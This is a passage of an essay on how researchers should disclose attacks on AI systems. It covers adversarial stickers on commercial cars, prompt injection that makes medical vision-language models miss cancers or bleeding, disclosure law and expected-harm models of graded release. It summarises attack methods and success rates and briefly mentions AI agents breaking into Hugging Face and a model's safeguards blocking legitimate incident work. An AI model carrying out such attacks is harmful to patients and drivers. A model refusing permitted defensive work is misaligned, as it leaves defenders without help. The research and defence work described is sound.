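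The argument is persuasive for weaknesses that all models share to a similar degree, but models of the same type can differ greatly. The private networks that Boenisch and colleagues tested differed greatly in robustness even when only the clipping limit changed. If a developer released one of the fragile networks for download, users could learn from a vulnerability identifier that they should replace it. NVIDIA has an interest in the question because it releases models, but it also makes some of the software that it would hold responsible instead.

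The people who run the CVE system tend to agree with NVIDIA. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. OpenAI (2025), which can assign CVE identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and other model safety problems from its policy. It also generally assigns no identifiers for flaws on its servers, where customers have nothing to update.

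In 2024, Cattell and Ghosh counted two CVE records for machine learning systems, one of them for Proofpoint's filter. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still gave a total of two. That total is too low if it includes applications such as GitLab, so it is weak evidence of how often AI products now receive CVE identifiers.

A recent CVE Program pilot leaves this unchanged because it concerns ordinary vulnerabilities found *with* AI. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary authority to assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. The pilot runs for an initial six months, and its rules, published as *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, never mention adversarial examples, membership inference or any other weakness of a model.

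One sentence in the rules refers to the AI companies' own "products and applications". But each record must identify a product by its repository or download and describe the affected versions as usefully as possible. A model that exists only as an online service could hardly meet these requirements. A downloadable model might, but nothing in the rules suggests that the pilot is meant for such cases. The CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI in July, which was also about the growing number of software flaws that AI tools find.

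### Legal risks for researchers

A researcher who attacks a vendor's live product may also break the law or her contract with the vendor. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns access without authorisation. Someone who submits an altered X-ray through her own account may not have gained unauthorised access. However, Musser and colleagues point out that the law also forbids damaging a computer without authorisation, and defines damage broadly enough to include impairing the integrity of a system or its data. It is unclear whether causing a wrong diagnosis would count as damage. Musser and colleagues advise against a new law on attacking AI, because it might criminalise legitimate research, and prefer to let the courts settle the question.

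A vendor can restrict research through its terms of service even if no hacking law applies. It might close a researcher's account or sue her for breach of contract. Cattell and Ghosh warn that a vendor can suppress embarrassing findings by refusing permission for research, withdrawing it, or attaching conditions to it. Hall and colleagues say that unclear and inconsistent policies leave AI researchers at risk.

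The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of this promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. These percentages imply that about 54 of the 264 vendors offer one. A researcher still has to check that the promise covers her test, because a vendor that excludes adversarial examples from its policy may not protect people who look for them. The promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

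Legislation had not filled these gaps by 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in May that Britain still had no statutory defence for security researchers. In the United States, exemptions from copyright law permit some research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe these exemptions as limited and call for safe harbours.

A researcher can avoid most of these risks by attacking an open model on her own computer, where there is no live service to damage.

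## What changes when the AI system can injure people?

A published attack could cause a crash if someone used it on a driving system, or hide a tumour if they used it on a hospital's classifier. The harm may be permanent, the repair may be slow, and the attacker may have to make the attack work in the physical world. Some of these differences make publishing riskier, while others make it less risky.

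### Permanent harm, slow repair and physical obstacles

If an attack makes an AI system miss a cancer and the patient dies, the hospital can't reverse the harm the way a bank can refund a stolen payment. An author can't take back a published paper either, but an author who withholds one today can still publish it next month. These are reasons to wait while a repair is being prepared. They don't justify waiting if attackers already use the weakness, or if people who knew about it could protect themselves, because injuries during the delay are just as permanent.

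Safety-critical AI systems can take longer to repair than a web service, which its vendor can often fix overnight. The vendor of a diagnostic classifier may have to retrain the model, validate it again on clinical data and sometimes get a regulator's approval, and a carmaker may have to recall cars. Until the products are repaired, anyone who has read about the attack can try it on them, which is a reason to withhold the details for longer.

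But publicity can also speed up a repair. Suppose attacks happen at a rate $\lambda_s$ while the weakness is secret and $\lambda_p$ once it is public, and the repair takes $T_s$ or $T_p$. Publication then means fewer attacks before the repair if

$$\lambda_p\,T_p<\lambda_s\,T_s.$$

If publicity cuts the repair time from 24 months to three, publication reduces the total number of attacks unless it makes them more than eight times as frequent. If publicity doesn't speed up the repair, any increase in the frequency of attacks makes publication worse for security.

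Attacks that are hard to carry out in the physical world are usually safer to publish. To fool a car's camera, an attacker has to print a pattern, take it to a road, and hope it works as the distance and light change, then repeat this at each new place. Most papers on altered images don't help with these obstacles. A paper that shows how to overcome them deserves more caution because it makes a real attack easier.

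### Attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, a car's sign recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; NDSS 2025) investigated whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to hide signs from them with printed stickers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one recognised both). The researchers had no access to the AI models inside the cars, so they designed the stickers using two public detectors. Three published attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph in an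 empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record failed every time. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign detection, and both worked on all three drives.

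Three drives are too few to show that a sticker works reliably. One that worked on only 37% of drives would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. The tests also don't cover rain, darkness or normal driving speeds. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car from five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

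They suspect that the success rate was low partly because the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for a second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed throughout its approach, but to make it see a sign that doesn't exist, he has to succeed only once. If the approach has $n$ stretches and the attack works in each with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chances of success are

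$$\text{hiding a sign: } p^{\,n},\qquad \text{faking a sign: } 1-(1-p)^{n}.$$

An attack that must hide the sign in all six stretches, and does so 90% of the time in each, succeeds 53% of the time. Faking a sign in at least one of the six succeeds almost as often, 47% of the time, even if the attack works only 10% of the time in each stretch.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it.

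An attacker could also learn from the analysis that fake signs may work better than hiding signs. In tests on research models, with memory taken into account, fake signs made with SIB succeeded 64.2% of the time and attempts to hide signs 12.4%. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the 6.67% figure is no reason to think that these cars would resist fake signs.

The code for the three original papers was not public, so the team had to rebuild the attacks with advice from the papers' authors, which a criminal would probably not have got.

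Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about the results and agreed not to reveal which models they had tested. The paper lists five possible models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, one of which was not tested. The maker of the vulnerable car can work on the problem, but owners can't find out that their car is affected.

Researchers can also warn manufacturers without testing their products. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an attack tested only on open-source models. The researchers still notified Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, whose systems resemble the design they had assumed, and included a way to detect the attack.

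Laboratory results can overstate or understate an attack's effect on a real system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss over 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports an attack that lures a camera drone towards the target it is following. Even the most transferable pattern carried over from one research model to another only 18.2% of the time, but the attack deceived all three commercial drones tested.

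### Attacks on medical imaging

Comparable tests of approved medical products are harder to find. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) looked for places where an attacker could feed false data into five devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. It analysed the designs but did not attack the devices.

Other researchers have attacked general-purpose commercial models that a hospital might use to interpret images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four of these models images of cancers from 18 patients. In 594 attacks, they told the model to report that the organ looked healthy, putting the instruction either in the typed request or as text inside an image.

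| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models were 2024 versions that weren't approved as diagnostic devices, and even without an attack they made too many errors for a hospital to rely on them. The attacks took place in a simulation. The paper's ethics statement says that public disclosure should encourage better defences, but doesn't mention telling the companies that make the models.

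A newer study suggests that the problem has eased in some models but not gone away. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video. With misleading text on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 50% for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on ten clips with visible bleeding, even Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about a quarter of the time when the text denied the bleeding. To add such text, an attacker would need access to the video feed between the camera and the model, for example through a compromised network connection.

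Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, caused the opposite error. When they added a visible radiology report to brain scans, all ten models they tested reported a tumour in every healthy patient. Text too faint for people to notice reduced median accuracy from 69% to 43%. But nobody had validated any of these models for diagnosis, and the typical model raised a false alarm on about 41% of healthy scans even without an attack.

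Attacks on specialised classifiers often look more powerful than they would be otherwise because researchers give themselves full access to the model. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), attacks with full access reduced accuracy to 0% on eye images, chest X-rays and skin images. Without that access, the same kind of attack left accuracy at up to 37.9%, depending on the task.

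In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) also used information from inside the classifier. They had an image generator redraw each X-ray so that it looked natural but misled the model. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of images in a test with one disease and 73.8% in a test with many diseases. Because the readings changed for about a quarter of the images in the second test, some of the model's new answers may have been reasonable.

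In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), adversarial training cut an attack's success rate in one CT task from nearly 50% to 7% without reducing the model's performance on the task. But the scans showed artificial test objects, so a vendor would have to repeat the experiment on patients' scans before relying on the result.

### The Jeep, Megamos and St. Jude disclosures

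In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while Andy Greenberg, a *Wired* journalist, drove it on a motorway. They had told Fiat Chrysler about the weakness about nine months earlier. The company had released an update days before Greenberg's article, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer, and the notice did not explain the danger. Three days after the article, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It also had the attackers' route through the mobile network blocked. Miller and Valasek published their research in August, but said they would leave out a step that had taken them months to work out.

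The timing suggests that publicity brought the repair considerably sooner, though a recall might have come anyway. The company said it knew of no injuries from such an attack. The demonstration is harder to defend, because it put other drivers at risk and the researchers could have made their point on a test track.

By contrast, the High Court in England granted Volkswagen a temporary injunction in June 2013 against publishing the algorithm of Megamos Crypto, a cipher that lets a car check that its key is genuine before the engine starts. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege had found weaknesses in the cipher and told the chip's maker about them roughly nine months before they planned to present a paper at USENIX Security 2013. The judge gave weight to academic freedom but was more concerned about the security of millions of cars. The researchers had extracted the algorithm from a program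 that anyone could buy, but he thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly.

After a settlement, the paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed. The delay would have protected drivers most if carmakers had used it to replace the chips, but they could not fix millions of existing keys with a software update. Meanwhile, skilled thieves could have extracted the algorithm from the same program. Owners who might have bought a steering lock had to wait two years for the full explanation.

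In August 2016 the security company MedSec took its findings about weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators to the investment firm Muddy Waters instead of telling St. Jude. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if the price fell, and MedSec was to receive part of the profit. Muddy Waters published the claims without full technical details, and the shares fell about 5% that day. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan said that one supposed device crash might have a harmless explanation.

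In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the transmitter that patients keep at home had exploitable weaknesses, and St. Jude began updating it automatically. The agency knew of no patient harmed by an attack. In August 2017 it announced an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which patients could get only at a clinic. It estimated from earlier updates that the risk of a complete loss of function was 0.003%. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if every patient had accepted the update, so for some patients the repair could have been more dangerous than the weakness.

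MedSec argued that St. Jude would have ignored a private report. The FDA later found, in a warning letter, that the company had not properly acted on an outside security assessment from 2014, which gives the argument some support. But MedSec could have reported the weaknesses to the FDA. Its financial interest also gave outsiders a reason to doubt claims that turned out to be partly right, at a time when patients needed to know whom to believe.

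None of these cases involved machine learning. The Jeep's repair carries over poorly, since no network operator can block a sticker on a stop sign. Leaving out one difficult step may also delay attackers less now that coding agents can do some of the missing work. Megamos is a closer match for weaknesses in models because the fault was in the design and had no simple patch. But the legal argument in that case would often fail, since a researcher who trains her own model on public images has no confidential algorithm to reveal. The St. Jude dispute carries over almost completely, because someone who profits from alarm could choose the few altered images that make a classifier look worst, and investors would struggle to check how often the attack works in a hospital.

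### Whom manufacturers must tell

The main disclosure laws for these products impose duties on manufacturers, not independent researchers. Most of these duties are to inform customers or authorities rather than the public.

| Law | What the manufacturer must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could reduce them | Deployers, such as hospitals |
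| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, then affected users |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 524B | A plan for finding, repairing and disclosing vulnerabilities | The FDA, when applying to sell the device |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. The Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly for resistance to errors and faults. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. If the hospital's vendor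 knew that altered scans fooled its classifier, it would probably have to tell the hospital. A published attack makes it harder for a vendor to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the *National Law Review* (July 2026), reports that an amending law moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Articles 13 and 15 directly to cars and leaves the details to vehicle legislation. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices similarly.

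Annex IV of the AI Act requires technical documentation to explain trade-offs among the ways of meeting the Act's requirements, but it doesn't single out privacy and robustness. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) therefore overstate the Act when they write, in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, that it explicitly requires transparency about trade-offs between the two. The documentation is for regulators, so a hospital may learn how robust its classifier is without learning what the vendor gave up to make it robust.

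The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. According to *Policy Pulse*'s summary, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure. In late June, *Policy Pulse* reported that the EU's platform for these reports was not yet formally in operation.

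A researcher's demonstration on her own copy would not trigger the duty, because no attacker is exploiting the weakness. Article 2 also excludes medical devices and motor vehicles covered by their own EU rules, so neither the hospital's classifier nor a car's sign recognition would normally fall under the Act. Hospital software that isn't a medical device might. For products the Act covers, a response team can inform the public about an incident when public awareness is necessary. From December 2027, manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, but they can delay publication to give users time to install the update.

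In the United States, section 524B applies to medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have procedures for coordinated disclosure and must provide updates, urgently if a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) cites a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 devices, 160 of them with publicly available exploits. It also describes FDA draft guidance from 2025 that lists model evasion, data poisoning and data leakage among the threats to AI devices.

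A manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must normally report this to the FDA within ten working days. Under guidance from 2016, the agency does not intend to enforce that duty for some cybersecurity repairs if nobody has died or been seriously harmed. To qualify, the manufacturer must also warn customers within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, distribute a validated repair within 60, and belong to an information-sharing group. These deadlines may be realistic for a flaw in the software that transmits the scans. Retraining and revalidating a classifier in 60 days would be much harder, although the FDA can approve some planned changes to a model in advance, so that the vendor doesn't have to file a new application for them.

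If the vendor leaves the product unchanged, none of the duties described here would require the vendor to tell patients that altered images can fool the classifier. Patients would have to learn that from the hospital or from published research.

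## How can authors decide what to release?

Someone who has found a way to fool the hospital's classifier doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and staying silent. In a graded release, she publishes some parts of a finding openly and delays, restricts or withholds others. She can reach a decision in seven steps:

1. State what is new, meaning what a reader could do with the paper that he couldn't do with work already in print.
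2. List everyone the work could affect.
3. Ask whether a remedy exists and who can apply it.
4. Compare the release options by the attacks each would enable and prevent.
5. Notify the people who can apply the remedy, and give them time to do so.
6. Publish the chosen parts together with the remedy, and say what is missing and why.
7. Record the reasons and the evidence for them, so that she can revisit the decision.

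For the first step, the most direct help comes from *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) by Partnership on AI, which brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The document asks authors to report how much a paper contributes, why they did the work, what might follow from it and how much computing it took. A larger contribution brings a greater duty to think about the consequences. The amount of computing indicates how many attackers could afford to repeat the work.

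These requests are part of the first of six recommendations. The second is to make it normal to discuss consequences. The other four are for people with more power than a single author. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier and commend staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

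### Listing everyone the work could affect

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps with the second step, which USENIX Security now requires by default. Direct stakeholders, such as the maintainers of the software under study, take part in the research or interact with it, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without any contact. The guide also counts adversaries as stakeholders, because they may misuse the results or lose an opportunity when defences improve.

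Applied to an attack on the hospital's classifier, its categories give a list like this:

| Group | How publication could help | How publication could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's developers | They learn what to repair | Urgent work, damage to the company's reputation |
| The hospital | It can add checks or question the vendor | It may have to stop using a helpful tool |
| Patients | Safer diagnoses after a repair | A wrong diagnosis or a privacy leak before it |
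| Adversaries | They may learn a method they can misuse | New defences may stop them |
| Other researchers | They can check the result and build on it | They may spread a dangerous method further |
| The author | Credit | Legal or professional trouble |

For adversaries, of course, the author wants the second column to be empty and the third to be full.

One of the guide's four worked examples is a tool that tests the software connecting small devices to a network. Davis and colleagues identify two risks. Attackers could exploit the newly described flaws before anyone repairs them, and they could use the tool to find flaws in other products. Updates deal with the first risk but not the second. (The example's text lists adversaries as direct stakeholders, while the guide's summary table lists them as indirect. The label matters less than remembering to include them.)

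The guide recommends doing the exercise twice, when the team sets its goals and when it works out the details, because new groups become apparent as a study develops. All four examples come from its authors' laboratory. They name the groups and risks but don't weigh one group's interests against another's, which an author still has to do.

Davis and colleagues also warn of a "chilling effect" in which researchers avoid dangerous subjects and defenders fall behind criminals and hostile states, who answer to no ethics board. They want reviewers to assess harm to real stakeholders, not "overblown hypothetical ones". The risk of falling behind is a good reason to study attacks, but it doesn't mean that authors should release every file.

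### The options, and whom to tell

Partnership on AI sorts release strategies by what the author limits. She can combine them.

| What she limits | Options |
|---|---|
| Timing | Wait for a repair; release weaker versions first; wait for a particular event; announce a release date in advance; set a date for reconsidering |
| Audience | Share with chosen specialists, or with people who ask and pass a check |
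| Material | Publish the insight without the code, part of the data, or a limited version of the model |
| Use | Attach a licence or contract that forbids passing the material on |

None of these measures will permanently stop a determined attacker, as Partnership on AI concedes, but they make misuse less convenient and give defenders time to prepare. Licences are the weakest measure because a criminal can ignore them.

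The organisation also suggests that authors consider why, a year from now, they might regret publishing and why they might regret not publishing. This pair of questions is useful because it covers both possible mistakes. Another suggested question is how soon a different group would make the same discovery. The answer helps authors decide how long to delay publication, though the likelihood of a rival paper doesn't by itself justify publishing.

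Finding the right people to notify can be awkward, because asking around may reveal that a dangerous method exists. For a model that anyone can download, Lent and colleagues suggest raising the issue on the platform that hosts it or writing to its developers. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that developers of an AI agent designed to break into systems in general have no single vendor to warn, because the agent does not exploit a particular flaw.

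An author who delays publication may lose credit to a rival. Partnership on AI proposes that she publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string computed from the file. When she later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she had written the paper by the date she published the hash.

### Comparing options with numbers

The expected-harm expression can help with the fourth step. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that defenders stop because of the release, averaged over five years. The change in the number of successful attacks is then

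$$E-(B+E)\,s,$$

where $E$ is the number of attacks the release enables and $B$ is the number that would succeed without it. A negative result means fewer attacks.

Every input in the next three examples is an assumption, and none comes from data.

### A trade-off measured on public data

Suppose the author has shown, using public images, that private training makes classifiers easier to fool. Assume 100 would-be attackers, half of whom would know this anyway. Assume that 2% of the others could use the paper and code, for one successful attack each:

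$$E=100\times0.5\times0.02\times1=1.$$

For the defenders, assume an 80% chance that they don't already know, a 50% chance that they can use the paper and code, and enough people to develop the fix. Assume also that the fix stops 75% of attacks and that half of the affected systems get it:

$$s=0.8\times0.5\times1\times0.75\times0.5=0.15.$$

We assume that without the code, half as many attackers and three fifths as many defenders can use the result. A 90-day delay removes about 5% of the five years for both sides. A private report reaches only the few vendors she can identify, and we assume that it stops 4% of attacks and never leaks. We also assume $B=20$.

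| Option | Assumed $E$ | Assumed $s$ | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | 15% | 1 − 21 × 0.15 = −2.15 |
| Paper without code | 0.5 | 9% | 0.5 − 20.5 × 0.09 = −1.35 |
| Full release after 90 days | 0.95 | 14% | 0.95 − 20.95 × 0.14 = −1.98 |
| Private report only | 0 | 4% | 0 − 20 × 0.04 = −0.80 |

Full release is best, and waiting 90 days is only slightly worse. The ranking depends mostly on $B$, the number of attacks that would have succeeded anyway, and $E$, the number that full release enables. If $B$ is seven and $E$ is one, full release gives 1 − 8 × 0.15 = −0.20 and a private report gives 0 − 7 × 0.04 = −0.28, so the private report is better because its total is lower. Full release becomes the better of the two when $B$ reaches about eight. If $B$ is 20, the private report is better only when $E$ is more than about 2.6.

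An author is unlikely to know whether the true $B$ is seven or 20. But if $B$ is seven, the best and worst options differ by only about a tenth of an attack over five years. In that case, she could reasonably choose based on other benefits, such as telling hospitals what they may have to give up for a privacy guarantee.

### Code that uses certificates to find smaller alterations

The next example is a program like the one Cullen and colleagues released, which uses robustness certificates to guide an attack. A vendor can defend against this attack by no longer showing how the model's votes are split, and can learn this from the paper alone. We therefore assume that the code adds little to defence but makes the attack much easier to use. We keep $B=20$ and assume a delay of six months.

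| Option | Assumed $E$ | Assumed $s$ | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 4 | 20% | 4 − 24 × 0.20 = −0.80 |
| Paper without code | 1 | 15% | 1 − 21 × 0.15 = −2.15 |
| Full release after six months | 3.6 | 18% | 3.6 − 23.6 × 0.18 = −0.65 |
| Private report only | 0 | 5% | 0 − 20 × 0.05 = −1.00 |

Publishing the paper without the code is now best, as long as the description alone doesn't let many people carry out the attack. If coding agents could rebuild the program so easily that the paper enabled more than about 2.4 attacks, a private report would be better. With three attacks, for example, the result of publishing the paper would be 3 − 23 × 0.15 = −0.45.

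The best choice depends on $B$, the number of attacks that would happen anyway. With $B=8$, a private report scores 0 − 8 × 0.05 = −0.40 and the paper scores 1 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.35, so the private report is slightly better, because lower scores are better. With $B=50$, full release is slightly better than the paper, at 4 − 54 × 0.20 = −6.80 against 1 − 51 × 0.15 = −6.65. The case for giving defenders the code gets stronger as attacks on certified models become more common, but on these assumptions releasing it is the right choice only above about 47 attacks. This calculation doesn't count the benefit of letting other researchers check the method.

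### A working attack on one medical device

The last finding is an attack on a single product, which its vendor can repair in a year. We assume one successful attack a year if nothing is released, two if only the paper is released, and three if everything is released. We also assume that the update, once ready, stops 90% of attacks if the weakness is public, but only 60% if it stays secret, because hospitals see less reason to install the update.

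Because timing matters, the table lists the attempts in years two to five separately. Under full release, for example, there are three attempts a year for four years, or 12 in total.

| Option | Attacks enabled (assumed) | Attacks prevented after the update | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 | −0.8 |
| Paper without code | 5 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | −2.2 |
| Full release after one year | 8 | 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 | −2.8 |
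| Private report only | 0 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | −2.4 |

Delayed release is slightly better, but the result depends on the two percentages. If the update stops 85% of attacks once the weakness is public, instead of 90%, delayed release gives 8 − 12 × 0.85 = −2.2 and the private report is better. The private report is also better if hospitals install updates so reliably that the secret repair stops 75% of attacks, which gives 0 − 4 × 0.75 = −3.0. If only one percentage changes, the private report becomes better when the update stops less than about 87% of attacks or the secret repair stops more than about 70%.

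The author can ask the vendor how many hospitals have installed the update and publish once enough of them have, instead of fixing a date. She can also combine two options by publishing the paper after a year and never releasing the code. The result is 4 − 8 × 0.9 = −3.2, which is better than all four rows. The vendor already has the code from her private report, and hospitals don't need it to install an update.

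If the vendor never repairs the device, publishing the attack after a year adds eight attacks and prevents none. If the researcher keeps it secret, there are no added attacks, but hospitals remain unaware of the risk. She could instead ask the regulator to warn hospitals about the attack's effect without describing the method, so that they have a radiologist read every scan.

### What authors released in 2026

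Two papers from 2026, both about attacks on ordinary computer systems, show how authors can release some parts of a finding and withhold others. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied self-spreading malware that uses a language model to plan its attacks. They withheld the program and left some details of the method out of the paper. They told several Canadian government bodies before releasing the paper, and planned to make their test environment public on publication. They were also working with their university to set up a process for vetted researchers to request the program.

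For each detail, they considered whether removing it would stop other researchers from meaningfully understanding the threat. That is a sensible test, though a reader can't tell how much the removals would slow an attacker. Their stakeholder list includes only the research team, the public and the research community. Had they followed the guide by Davis and colleagues, they would also have included the people who run computer networks. A network's own security staff may need the material most, and it is unclear whether they would count as qualified researchers.

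Heldt and colleagues were cautious for a different reason, which was that some of the software flaws in their study had no fix yet. They withheld the target software, exploit instructions, patches and full records of what the AI agents did. They released anonymised results and the scripts that turn those results into the paper's tables, and replaced the names of some types of flaw with group numbers. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic but not whether a particular exploit worked. The team acknowledges this limitation and offers controlled access. They also kept the tasks private because future models might learn the published answers and score well without solving the tasks.

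*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tests coding agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems, needed less secrecy. Its release includes the test code, results for every attempt and a few edited records of the agents' work, but not the full logs, which would have given readers a large collection of attack code.

Such care seems to be uncommon. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audits papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Of the 54 papers covered in its 2026 version, 39% released their code, 11% withheld it but printed the prompts that drive the attack, and only 7% withheld it or restricted access to it for security reasons. The other 43% didn't mention whether their code was available.

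### Objections to graded release

One objection to withholding code is that others can't check the result. Independent artifact review could partly answer this if a conference asked a reviewer to run the program on an isolated machine and state publicly what she had confirmed. Heldt and colleagues partly do this by letting reviewers request access through the conference while both sides stay anonymous. Such a review would catch a program that doesn't work, but not a misleading test, like the one on private models that Boenisch and colleagues exposed by trying a different attack. If only appointed reviewers can experiment, researchers will find fewer such mistakes.

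Vetted access can be unfair. Partnership on AI notes that anyone can claim to be a researcher, that checking takes resources and that the people who check may face accusations of gatekeeping. A busy author will find it easiest to approve colleagues at famous universities. Written criteria, a deadline for answers and a right of appeal would help, especially if somebody other than the author decides who gets access. The criteria should also admit people who defend systems for a living, such as hospital engineers.

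Even a fair process may be too slow or too rigid in an emergency. Happe and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work and it had to switch to a model that anyone can download. That case concerns access to a model rather than a paper's code, but a hospital under attack could face the same obstacle.

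The hardest objection to answer is that a clear description is enough to rebuild withheld code, and it grows stronger as coding agents improve. Partnership on AI imagines an organisation that holds back part of its work, and a student who reconstructs the system from the rest. Withholding code may also hurt defenders more than attackers, who, as Lent and colleagues put it, will always make time to rebuild an attack. "Always" is too strong, since many would-be attackers give up or choose an easier method, but the worry is reasonable. An author can test it before she submits by giving the draft to a colleague or a coding agent without access to her code, in an isolated environment, and timing how long they take to build a working version. If it takes an afternoon, withholding the code mostly inconveniences defenders, and she should decide whether to publish the method itself. If it takes a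 skilled person months, withholding the code delays attackers significantly. She would have to repeat the test as coding agents improve.

### Signs of a weak justification

Some reasons for releasing an attack sound better than they are. A reviewer, or an author rereading her own ethics statement, can look for these:

- The paper claims that attackers already know the method but cites no earlier publication, incident or tool. If the claim is true, it also needs to explain why defenders don't know.
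- It promises to help defenders but names no defence, or nobody who could install one. Only 31% of the papers in the audit by Happe and Cito gave defenders any advice on protecting themselves, and most of that advice was generic.
- It aims to "raise awareness", a common justification in the papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed, without saying whose awareness or what those people should do next.
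- It argues that the attack is too weak to misuse. According to Happe and colleagues, authors of attacking agents often say so, but one such agent became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer language models. Anyone who has the code can make that substitution.
- It describes a safe experiment as if that made the release safe. Happe and Cito found that 91% of papers described controls on the experiment, such as an isolated network. While 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work, only 15% reported a concrete measure against it.

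Reasons for withholding deserve the same suspicion. Partnership on AI warns that a company may cite responsible publication when it wants to protect its intellectual property. An author who withholds code for safety should be able to say which attack she fears, who could carry it out only with the code, and what would have to change before she released the code.
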